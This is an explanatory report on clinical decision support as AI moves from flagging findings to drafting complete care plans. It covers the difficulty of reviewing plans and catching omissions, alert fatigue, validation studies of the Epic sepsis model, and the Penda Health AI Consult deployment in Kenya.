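# Keeping medical AI within scope as it moves from flagging findings to proposing complete care plans

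## What changes when AI proposes a plan instead of a flag

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice at the point of care. Developers built the first systems more than 40 years ago. By 2017, more than 90% of US hospitals and 80% of clinics had electronic records that included some form of it, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from PSNet, the patient-safety site of the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Much of this software flags one problem at a time, such as a documented allergy or two drugs that interact.

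Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on text that can read a patient's record and write advice in ordinary language. They can go beyond flagging a finding and write a care plan, a linked set of decisions for one patient that covers diagnosis, tests, treatment with doses, referral and follow-up. Two systems, MIRA and AMIE, have written such plans in simulation. In Utah, an AI recommends prescription renewals under an agreement meant to let it act alone.

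### Five outputs for one patient

Suppose a 74-year-old man comes to a clinic with palpitations, and a heart tracing shows atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. He has high blood pressure and reduced kidney function, and he takes ibuprofen for a bad knee. The man is invented, though Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, sketch a similar case. Software could help his doctor in five ways, in rough order of scope:

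1. A flag. The doctor orders an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots, and a warning appears that ibuprofen taken with it raises the risk of bleeding. The next step is up to the doctor.
2. A single recommendation. The software suggests one anticoagulant at one dose.
3. Comments on the clinician's own plan. The doctor writes up the diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. An LLM reads the draft and points out that it contains no repeat kidney test.
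4. A complete plan for sign-off. The LLM reads the record and drafts ten linked decisions: the diagnosis, an estimate of stroke risk, blood tests, an ultrasound of the heart, the choice of anticoagulant, its dose, a drug to slow the heart rate, a substitute for ibuprofen, a referral to a cardiologist and a date for the next visit. Nothing takes effect until the doctor approves it, which is what sign-off means.
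5. An action within set limits. Six months later the software renews the anticoagulant prescription itself, provided that the man's latest kidney results fall inside a range that the clinic fixed beforehand. If they do not, it sends the request to a doctor.

Published scales tend to sort medical AI by who has the final say. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* has an "advisory" level for any system whose diagnoses or treatment plans a clinician must approve. *From Algorithm to Bedside* puts risk alerts and treatment-pathway prompts in the same yellow zone of its traffic-light scale and requires human review for both. These groupings make sense if review works equally well for small and large outputs. The list of five outputs above separates flags from plans because reviewing a plan is so different from reviewing a flag.

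Scope discipline means setting limits in advance on what an AI may output or do, and widening them only on evidence gathered for the wider task. A good record of ibuprofen warnings, for example, would not justify letting the same software write the man's whole plan. Dinc and Ardic argue for a similar approach, which they call "bounded autonomy". They would limit which patients and conditions a system covers, which actions it may take and how risky a decision it may make alone, then relax those limits gradually through formal validation. Their article is a viewpoint, and no trial of the scheme supports it.

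PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) describes alert fatigue as busy clinicians becoming desensitised to safety warnings, so that they ignore important ones along with trivial ones. An override is a clinician's decision to dismiss an alert and carry on. Automation bias means relying too readily on automated advice, either by acting on wrong advice or by missing what the system left out. Deskilling happens when clinicians lose a skill because they rely on a tool to do the task for them. The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the same circumstances, and courts measure alleged negligence against it.

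### Why a plan is harder to check

*Issue Brief #27*, written by Biro and Salvador for AHRQ, describes a shift in the clinician's role from decision-maker to AI reviewer. It adds that this arrangement depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. How much this matters depends on what they have to review. To check the ibuprofen warning, the doctor looks at the medication list and decides whether the risk is worth taking, but checking the ten-part plan takes much more work.

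Several parts of a care plan can depend on the same information. Kidney function, for example, affects the choice of anticoagulant, the dose and the timing of the next blood test. If the LLM used an old kidney result from the record, all three may be wrong, but the plan will still read well because they are consistent with one another.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* that AI systems often made potentially harmful decisions on the way to an acceptable diagnosis. They replayed 300 cases to the systems step by step, releasing at each step only the evidence that clinicians could have had by then, and clinicians rated a sample of the resulting decisions for potential harm. The cases came from a cardiology department in China, a US hospital database and a public set of vignettes, or written test cases. Among the Chinese cases in which the AI reached an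 acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision with potential for moderate or severe harm. The share was 76.2% in the US cases and 39.6% in the vignettes. No patient received this care, and potential harm is hard to rate consistently. When ten annotators with clinical backgrounds judged the same 50 errors, their agreement on which ones carried moderate or severe risk was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, a doctor who looked only at the final diagnosis would have missed many potentially harmful decisions.

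Correcting one part of a plan does not make the rest safe either. Chen and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback on the AI's first error in 150 cases. A correction that gave the problem, the right action and the reason resolved 73.6% of the errors, while a bare instruction to reconsider resolved 24.8%. But another potentially unsafe problem, unrelated to the first, appeared within the next two steps after 30.2% of the detailed corrections and 19.7% of the bare instructions. A doctor who corrects the man's dose and asks the LLM to update everything else therefore still has to check the new plan.

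Omissions are harder still to spot. A doctor can check a wrong dose against what they know, but nothing on the page prompts them to notice a missing kidney test. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) scored AI advice on 100 cases adapted from real requests by primary care doctors to specialists, and found that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A trusted but incomplete answer, they write, "looks identical to one that is comprehensive". Their strict scoring often counted an action as omitted when the AI had implied it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might reasonably expect to add. The true figure is therefore probably lower, though a plan for sign-off is supposed to include follow-up.

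Omissions are common in simpler documents too. *OmitEHR* (2026) presents a method for finding facts that AI-written hospital summaries leave out. In 24 of 25 summaries tested, the method found at least one omission that two clinicians independently confirmed. The clinicians often disagreed about which omissions were clinically meaningful. At least one of them judged 141 of the 250 candidate omissions meaningful, but both did so for only 71.

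A second AI asked to check a care plan for gaps may miss many of them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of AI-style clinical notes, one sound and one with a single flaw, to measure how often an LLM judge gave the flawed note the lower score. The eight judge designs did so 79% to 94% of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when content had been omitted. Guessing would give 50%. Fox and colleagues suggest that omissions are harder to catch because they leave no text to point at. Results improved when the AI first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of their two methods still detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

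It is less clear whether people share this weakness. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard for reviewers to catch because they have to recognise what is absent. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors. That result is encouraging, but it concerns notes, which a checker can compare with the consultation. A care plan has no such original, so doctors can compare it only with their own idea of what the patient needs.

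A full check therefore requires the doctor to read the record, work out what a good plan would contain and compare it with the AI's. To judge completeness in their 100 cases, Wu and colleagues had physicians rate 4,249 possible actions, or more than 40 per case. No clinic could do that for every patient, but the number gives a sense of how much a reviewer might have to consider beyond what the AI wrote down.

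More detailed plans also take more work to review. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, the cardiologist Eric Topol contrasts a primary care doctor who wrote "give an antibiotic" with an AI that prescribed amoxicillin 500 mg, three tablets daily for seven days, and added a check for penicillin allergy. The AI's answer is far more useful, but a reviewer has to check the drug, strength, frequency, duration and precaution before approving it.

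Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This keeps their check independent, but it also requires them to do much of the work that the AI's plan was supposed to save, so doctors in a busy clinic will be tempted to read the draft first and approve it if it looks sensible.

### A ten-part plan in numbers

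A calculation with illustrative figures shows how errors add up. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake in one part of the plan doesn't make a mistake in another more likely, and that the doctor is equally likely to catch any error.

Suppose each part of the man's ten-part plan is right 98% of the time. The chance that all ten are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 82%, so about 18% of such plans contain at least one error. Now suppose the doctor catches 70% of errors. The chance that any given part goes out wrong falls from 2% to 0.6%, and the share of plans that go out with at least one error is:

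1 − 0.994¹⁰ ≈ 0.06, or about 6%.

A single recommendation with the same reliability and the same reviewer would still be wrong after review 0.6% of the time. The doctor would have to catch about 90% of the errors to bring the plan's figure down to 2%, the error rate of a single unchecked recommendation.

The 70% catch rate is a guess, and reported figures fall on both sides of it. Chen and colleagues cite a real deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation, so about 42% did not. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of about 88%. If these rates applied to care plans, about 11% of ten-part plans would go out with an error at the first rate and about 2% at the second. Neither task is the same as checking a plan, so the range is only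 a rough guide.

The assumption that errors are independent is shakier, because parts of a plan that share a premise will probably go wrong together. Fewer plans would then contain any error, but the faulty ones would contain more errors on average. In the extreme case, where all ten parts are either right or wrong together, only 2% of plans would be faulty, but every part of those plans would be wrong.

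The doctor and the AI may also make errors on the same patients. Amoei and colleagues give a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases in which the clinician is wrong in 9.5% and the AI in 7.5%, including 1.5% where both are wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.71% of cases, about half as many. This clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases overall but in 20% of the cases that the AI gets wrong, which are the cases where the check matters. A similar pattern appeared in a 1986 software experiment that Amoei and colleagues cite, in which 27 independently developed versions of a program failed together substantially more often than independence would predict. A 1985 paper had already argued that this should be expected because some inputs are hard for everyone. If some patients are likewise hard for both the doctor and the AI, a doctor who catches 70% of errors in general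 will catch fewer of the AI's, and the 6% is too low.

### Three questions for each case

*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should grow with an AI's autonomy, what level of review remains meaningful, or who is accountable when AI-supported action contributes to harm. These three questions apply to every case, from a drug alert to an automatic renewal.

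A clinician who has the right to reject an AI's plan also needs the time and information to find mistakes in it, including missing steps.

The doctor who signs off the man's plan can judge it because they have written many of their own. If the AI writes most plans, that ability may fade. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes this from "never-skilling", where a trainee never develops the ability because the AI does the thinking that would have built it. Either would weaken the doctor's review just as clinics came to depend on it more.

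A clinician's signature on an AI-proposed plan is little evidence of how much that clinician could have caught, even though it makes them the obvious person to answer for harm. *From Algorithm to Bedside* places systems that transfer liability to clinicians who lack meaningful control in its red zone, which covers systems to avoid unless there is formal evidence and governance.

The cases are ordered roughly by how much the AI is allowed to do. They start with drug alerts and sepsis alerts, then move to comments on clinicians' plans, complete plans submitted for approval, and prescription renewals in Utah. Evidence on clinicians' skill from Polish colonoscopy centres follows, then regulation and liability, which apply to all five kinds of output.

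## Drug and sepsis alerts: how warnings came to be ignored

Prescribing software generates drug-interaction alerts from a database of drug pairs that can cause harm when taken together. When the doctor selects an anticoagulant for the man with atrial fibrillation, the software looks up its pairing with each drug on his medication list, finds a match with the ibuprofen and interrupts the order. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, the message explains the interaction and its possible effects, and often recommends monitoring, a different dose or stopping a drug. The doctor then changes the order or overrides the alert, often by picking a reason from a list.

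These rules take little account of the patient. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* explains that companies supplying interaction databases lack ready access to clinical details, so they rate each pair of drugs for a generic situation. A man who takes ibuprofen once a month may therefore trigger the same warning as one who takes it three times a day. Companies probably also have an incentive to include more warnings, because people can blame them if they leave one out and a patient bleeds, while hardly anyone will hold them responsible for the few seconds a doctor loses to a needless warning.

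### How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) still cited that range in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, and newer figures are no better. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians overrode 79.8% of drug interaction alerts overall, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Override rates for allergy alerts can be even higher. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that prescribers at a large hospital in Alabama overrode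 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy alerts they received in 2023.

Many of these overrides were probably justified. Only 9.7% of the Alabama alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list; the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, often after staff had recorded the allergy. Interaction alerts can be similarly unhelpful. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified any action before the patient's next regular visit. Even alerts for "very severe" interactions may rarely need a response. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of these alerts, yet pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases.

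Other studies are less reassuring. In *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020) judged only 45.4% of overrides appropriate and counted 5.1 adverse drug events per 100 overrides. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies.

Some of that spread probably comes from differences between types of alert. In a study of nearly 340,000 overrides at one institution, summarised by AHRQ PSNet, nearly all overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of warnings about kidney function or age were not. The man in the example is 74 and has reduced kidney function, so the warnings that matter most for him are the kinds that clinicians there were usually wrong to override.

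Clinicians who expect alerts to be useless may stop distinguishing serious alerts from minor ones. In Alabama, prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of alerts about milder ones. Some of those patients may have tolerated the drug before, so these rates don't prove that prescribers ignored severity. But physicians at the hospital told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect an alert and choose a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default option. The extent of the harm is uncertain because only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured clinical outcomes.

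Ancker and colleagues tested whether alert fatigue arises because too many alerts overload clinicians or because clinicians grow used to alerts they see often. They analysed about 1.27 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received between 2010 and 2013. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and a further 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Clinicians with more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of six newly launched reminders did not decline over time.

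These results support overload as the explanation, although they come from comparing clinicians rather than from an experiment. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which clinicians did seem to grow used to an alert asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial. The clinicians' response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The researchers could learn little about this effect from drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them from the start.

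### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs, and early antibiotics save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold set by the hospital.

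In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the main results. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the model had a 63% chance of scoring the one with sepsis higher (its area under the curve), compared with 50% for guessing.

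Epic had reported 76% to 83%. The gap is partly because Epic dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team removed scores that came after clinicians had already acted, since an alert at that point is of little use. Epic disputed the study and argued that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. That would produce fewer false alarms, but the model, which already missed two-thirds of cases, would miss even more.

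In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found worse results for the original version in two county emergency departments in Texas. It caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The new version's area under the curve was 82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the original on the same patients. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) also tested the new version in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*,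 as did Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

| Study | Version and setting | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Patients to assess per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Original, one health system | about 33% | 12% | 8 |
| Ostermayer and colleagues | Original, two emergency departments | 14.7% | 7.6% | about 13 |
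| Wong and colleagues (2026) | Second, four health systems | 60% (fixed for comparison) | 13–26% | 4–8 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second, nine hospitals | 82.4% | 11.4% | about 9 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, three hospitals | 62% | 14.5% | about 7 |

The studies used different thresholds and definitions of sepsis, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The second version is still clearly better, but most of the patients it flags do not have sepsis.

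The table counts patients rather than alerts, and staff may have to deal with many alerts for one patient. Wong and colleagues estimated in 2026 that a hospital would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. Some patients also develop sepsis too early for the model to help. At the Michigan site, 30.1% of those with sepsis met the criteria within an hour and before a blood count was available, when the model's scores are unreliable.

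### Why a fairly accurate alert is mostly false alarms

Most of these false alarms come from the rarity of sepsis. In the hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. The model flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis (its sensitivity) and raised no alert in 87.6% of the stays without it (its specificity). In 1,000 stays:

- 33 patients have sepsis, and the model flags 62% of them, or about 20.
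- 967 patients do not, and the model wrongly flags 12.4% of them, or about 120.

Only about 20 of the 140 flagged patients have sepsis, which is six false alarms for every correct one. In general, if p is the share of patients with the condition:

share of alerts that are correct = (p × sensitivity) ÷ [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

Catching every case of sepsis would raise the share of correct alerts only from 14.5% to about 22%, because the 120 false alarms would remain. At the current sensitivity, half the alerts would be correct only if the model avoided false alarms in about 98% of patients without sepsis.

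Another option is to use the alert only where sepsis is more common. If one patient in five had sepsis, 56% of alerts would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. But sensitivity and specificity can differ between patient groups. Among people over 69, Tuttle and colleagues found sepsis in 7.0% of stays, about twice the overall rate, yet only 13.7% of flagged patients had it. Specificity was lower in this group, at 67.8%, perhaps because older patients who are ill for other reasons often resemble patients with sepsis.

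An alert that is usually wrong can still be worth having if checking is quick and missing a case is dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. A warning in the record, combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Over the next four weeks, patients in that group also spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. The trial tested the warning and the message together, so the benefit may have depended on a second person being told to act.

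### Fewer and better alerts

Hospitals can sort alerts by severity and interrupt doctors only for the serious ones. AI Consult, an LLM tool used in Kenyan clinics, applies the same idea with traffic-light colours. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a three-level system at a specialist hospital in Shanghai. Doctors could ignore a reminder, but a warning required them to revise the prescription or give a reason, and a mandatory alert blocked the prescription until they revised it. The system stopped 0.99% of flagged prescriptions at the reminder level, 54.2% at the warning level and 96.9% at the mandatory level. The mandatory figure mostly reflects the block. The higher rate for warnings than for reminders suggests that asking for a reason makes doctors reconsider, although the levels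 may also have covered different kinds of error.

An older comparison of two hospitals supports the same conclusion. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the hospital that sorted alerts by severity, compared with 34% at the one that did not, according to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*. Other differences between the hospitals could explain some of that gap.

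Removing low-value alerts can quickly and substantially reduce the number prescribers see. At the teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of very severe interaction alerts, one combination of two types of anticoagulant caused 49.8% of those alerts. Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts because the patients had apparently tolerated the drug before. They acknowledge that if prescribers override alerts automatically, past prescriptions are weaker evidence that anyone had decided the drug was safe.

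Clinicians can still override alerts inappropriately after many unimportant ones have been removed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined practices that had already screened out many unimportant drug interaction alerts. Clinicians accepted 40% of the remaining alerts, a high rate for this field. But when researchers reviewed a sample of overrides by the 62 clinicians who dismissed alerts most often, they judged about a third inappropriate.

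Muting repeat alerts is riskier for sepsis. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing the model for eight hours after each alert, its area under the curve, measured per prediction, fell from 62% to 53%, close to chance. They suggest that an early false alarm in a patient who later develops sepsis can silence a later alert that would have mattered.

Machine learning can also decide which drug alerts to show. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports that one such system, MedGuard, raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and that doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. In some of those cases the doctor only added a missing diagnosis to the record, which is easier to agree to than changing the drug. The study also had no comparison group.

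*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that another system, MedAware, produced about a hundredth as many alerts as the older rule-based software at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware can also find new problems. In a study at two Boston medical centres, the existing software would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's alerts, and reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample clinically valid. These results are promising, but acceptance and validity rates only describe the alerts that appear, so a hospital also needs to know how many dangerous prescriptions the system fails to flag.

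### Would a complete plan cure alert fatigue?

An AI that writes complete plans could, in principle, make many alerts unnecessary. It would read the man's kidney results and see the ibuprofen before choosing an anticoagulant, so the doctor would receive one plan with a suitable dose and a different painkiller. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accepted more reminders when they received fewer, which lends this some support. The timing would also be better, since a doctor who opens a care plan is at least ready to think about treatment. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason.

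But a care plan reduces interruptions without reducing the number of decisions. Ancker and colleagues describe overload as having too much information and too little time to pick out what matters. Ten linked decisions in one document could overload a clinician as easily as ten pop-ups, particularly if the one that needs attention looks like the other nine.

Doctors could also come to approve plans as automatically as they dismiss alerts. They learn to dismiss alerts because doing so usually turns out fine, and approving a good AI's plans would usually turn out fine too. Suppose 2% of plans contain a serious error and a doctor signs 20 a day. The doctor will see a faulty plan about once every two and a half working days, and carefully checking the other 98% will turn up nothing serious. As the AI improves, checking will seem even less worthwhile.

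Time limits can make approval automatic. When a doctor gave a reason for keeping a prescription that had triggered a warning, a system in Shanghai sent the prescription to a pharmacist if one was online. If the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds, the system issued the prescription. This happened with 295 of the 1,384 prescriptions sent for review, or 21%.

Approving AI care plans without reading them is a more worrying habit than dismissing alerts unread, because the doctor goes ahead with the AI's decision. After dismissing an alert, they at least go ahead with a prescription they chose themselves. Unread approval is a form of automation bias, the opposite failure to alert fatigue.

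Clinics that adopt AI-written plans therefore have good reason to keep a short list of severe drug interaction alerts for the prescriptions in those plans. The alerts follow fixed rules that don't depend on the LLM's reasoning, so they could catch a dangerous combination that the LLM overlooked, and doctors are more likely to read alerts they rarely see. However, the alerts would not catch anything the plan left out.

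## AI Consult in Kenya: a language model that flags errors in a clinician's plan

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, which handle about 400,000 visits a year. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a supervised internship and can diagnose and prescribe independently. Penda's AI Consult is an LLM tool that reads the officer's notes during the visit and points out possible errors and gaps. Like the third of the five outputs for the man with atrial fibrillation, its feedback comments on the clinician's own plan.

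*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda had already built fixed-rule reminders for some common conditions into its record system in 2019 and 2020. Together with other quality work, the reminders raised adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. But they helped only with those conditions, and Penda's officers treat patients of every age with almost any complaint.

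### The first version: advice on request

In February 2024 Penda added a button that sent the patient's record to an LLM. The officer chose the kind of advice, with options including a management plan for the diagnosis. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months, and that 23% of requests were for management plans. Some officers asked for advice only when a case seemed complex, so they got no second opinion when they were confident but wrong.

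In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits in which officers had used the first version of AI Consult. In 62% of these visits, the officers did not change their notes in response to the AI. The reviewers judged that 7.8% of the AI's responses contained a harmful recommendation. Officers acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The 42% catch rate used earlier for the ten-part plan comes from this deployment.

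Inertia may explain part of the gap between those two percentages, which could also suggest that officers were drawn to bad advice. When the researchers audited the most serious cases, they found that the AI had mostly failed to object to something, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. An officer who then changed nothing would appear to have followed harmful advice, whereas following good advice usually meant changing the plan.

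The second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025, checks every visit automatically. It comments on what the officer has written and no longer offers a management plan on request.

### How each check works

1. The officer fills in a field for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications. When the officer moves to another field, the record system sends everything entered so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o.
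2. The instructions sent with the record describe Penda's clinics, summarise the relevant guidelines and give examples of problems that deserve each colour.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
4. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.
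5. The officer changes the entry or leaves it as it is. A change triggers another check.

Only red alerts interrupt the officer, and even these don't block the plan.

In one example from Korom and colleagues, a two-year-old came in vomiting and the officer diagnosed acute bacterial tonsillitis. The diagnosis didn't mention anaemia, which a blood test in the record showed. A red alert flagged the blood result and recommended looking for a cause such as iron deficiency, and the officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses. The AI could catch this omission because the record contained the evidence. But the alert did not flag the diagnosis of bacterial tonsillitis, although a test for streptococcus, the most common bacterial cause, was negative. An officer who has dealt with a red alert still can't assume that the rest of the plan is sound.

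### Fewer alerts, at the right moment

Penda first considered running the check when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the next steps, and changing them was awkward. Running the check as the officer left each field gave the officer time to reconsider.

Early versions also produced too many alerts. Red alerts kept appearing because parts of the patient's history were missing, and asking officers to record all of it would have changed their practice too much. Penda made the tool more lenient about missing history but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool also raised alerts about missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. Penda made most of these changes by rewriting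 the instructions and examples given to the model, because there was no numerical cut-off to adjust.

Other problems came from the software around the model. Acknowledging one red alert could trigger a check on a field the officer was still filling in, which produced another red alert. Officers also waited for alerts that never came, until Penda added the green tick to show that a check had finished. When many clinics used the tool at once, responses arrived too late to be useful, and engineers had to bring the average response time below three seconds. Officers gave a "thumbs down" to about 13% of the responses they rated in the first two weeks, and to between 4% and 7% afterwards.

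### Shadow mode and the "left in red" rate

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its officers in early 2025. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, checking the notes and logging its responses without showing them to the officers. This let Penda count the alerts those officers would have received.

Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category was red. If an officer fixed the problem, the next check would probably be yellow or green. A visit left in red could mean the officer had not seen the alert, had not read it or disagreed with it.

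In the first month the left-in-red rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing officers the alerts had made little difference. Penda reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound, and then began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Experienced colleagues at each clinic coached the officers, and training sessions covered real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Managers told officers how their rates compared with their peers'. Some officers had been writing their notes after the patient left to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. The rate fell to 20% among officers who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% in the shadow group.

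Ranking officers in this way encourages them to clear red alerts, whether or not the alerts are right. To see how well the colours matched the quality of care, Korom and colleagues compared the final colour with independent physicians' ratings of the same visits:

| Part of the visit | Rated errors when left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
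| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Red was a useful warning for everything except tests, where the colours gave officers almost no information. But the physicians found no clinically meaningful error in about a third of the treatments left in red, so an officer who tried to clear every alert would sometimes change a reasonable plan. Green was also less reassuring than it looks, because the physicians found an error in a third of the treatments that ended with a green tick.

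### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied this rollout at 15 of the clinics. They report 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their results total 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which officers had AI Consult.

During the main study period, from March to mid-April, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in choosing tests. The reduction in treatment errors amounts to one fewer visit with an error in every 14. These figures imply that physicians still found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with about 57% without it. In the month before coaching began, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could easily have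 been due to chance.

OpenAI advised on the tool's development, funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and helped to analyse and report the results. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings offer some protection against bias, but agreement between raters was low. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

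The physicians also judged care from the notes alone. Officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters by the end of the study compared with 490 in the other group, so some of the improvement may have been in their documentation rather than their care. Korom and colleagues also had OpenAI's own models rate the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that notes shaped by one LLM's feedback may score better with another.

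It is unclear whether patients in the AI group got better faster. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour is also a poor guide to the quality of care. Those given an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they expected.

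The improvement came with longer visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, and most of the difference came from visits with many checks.

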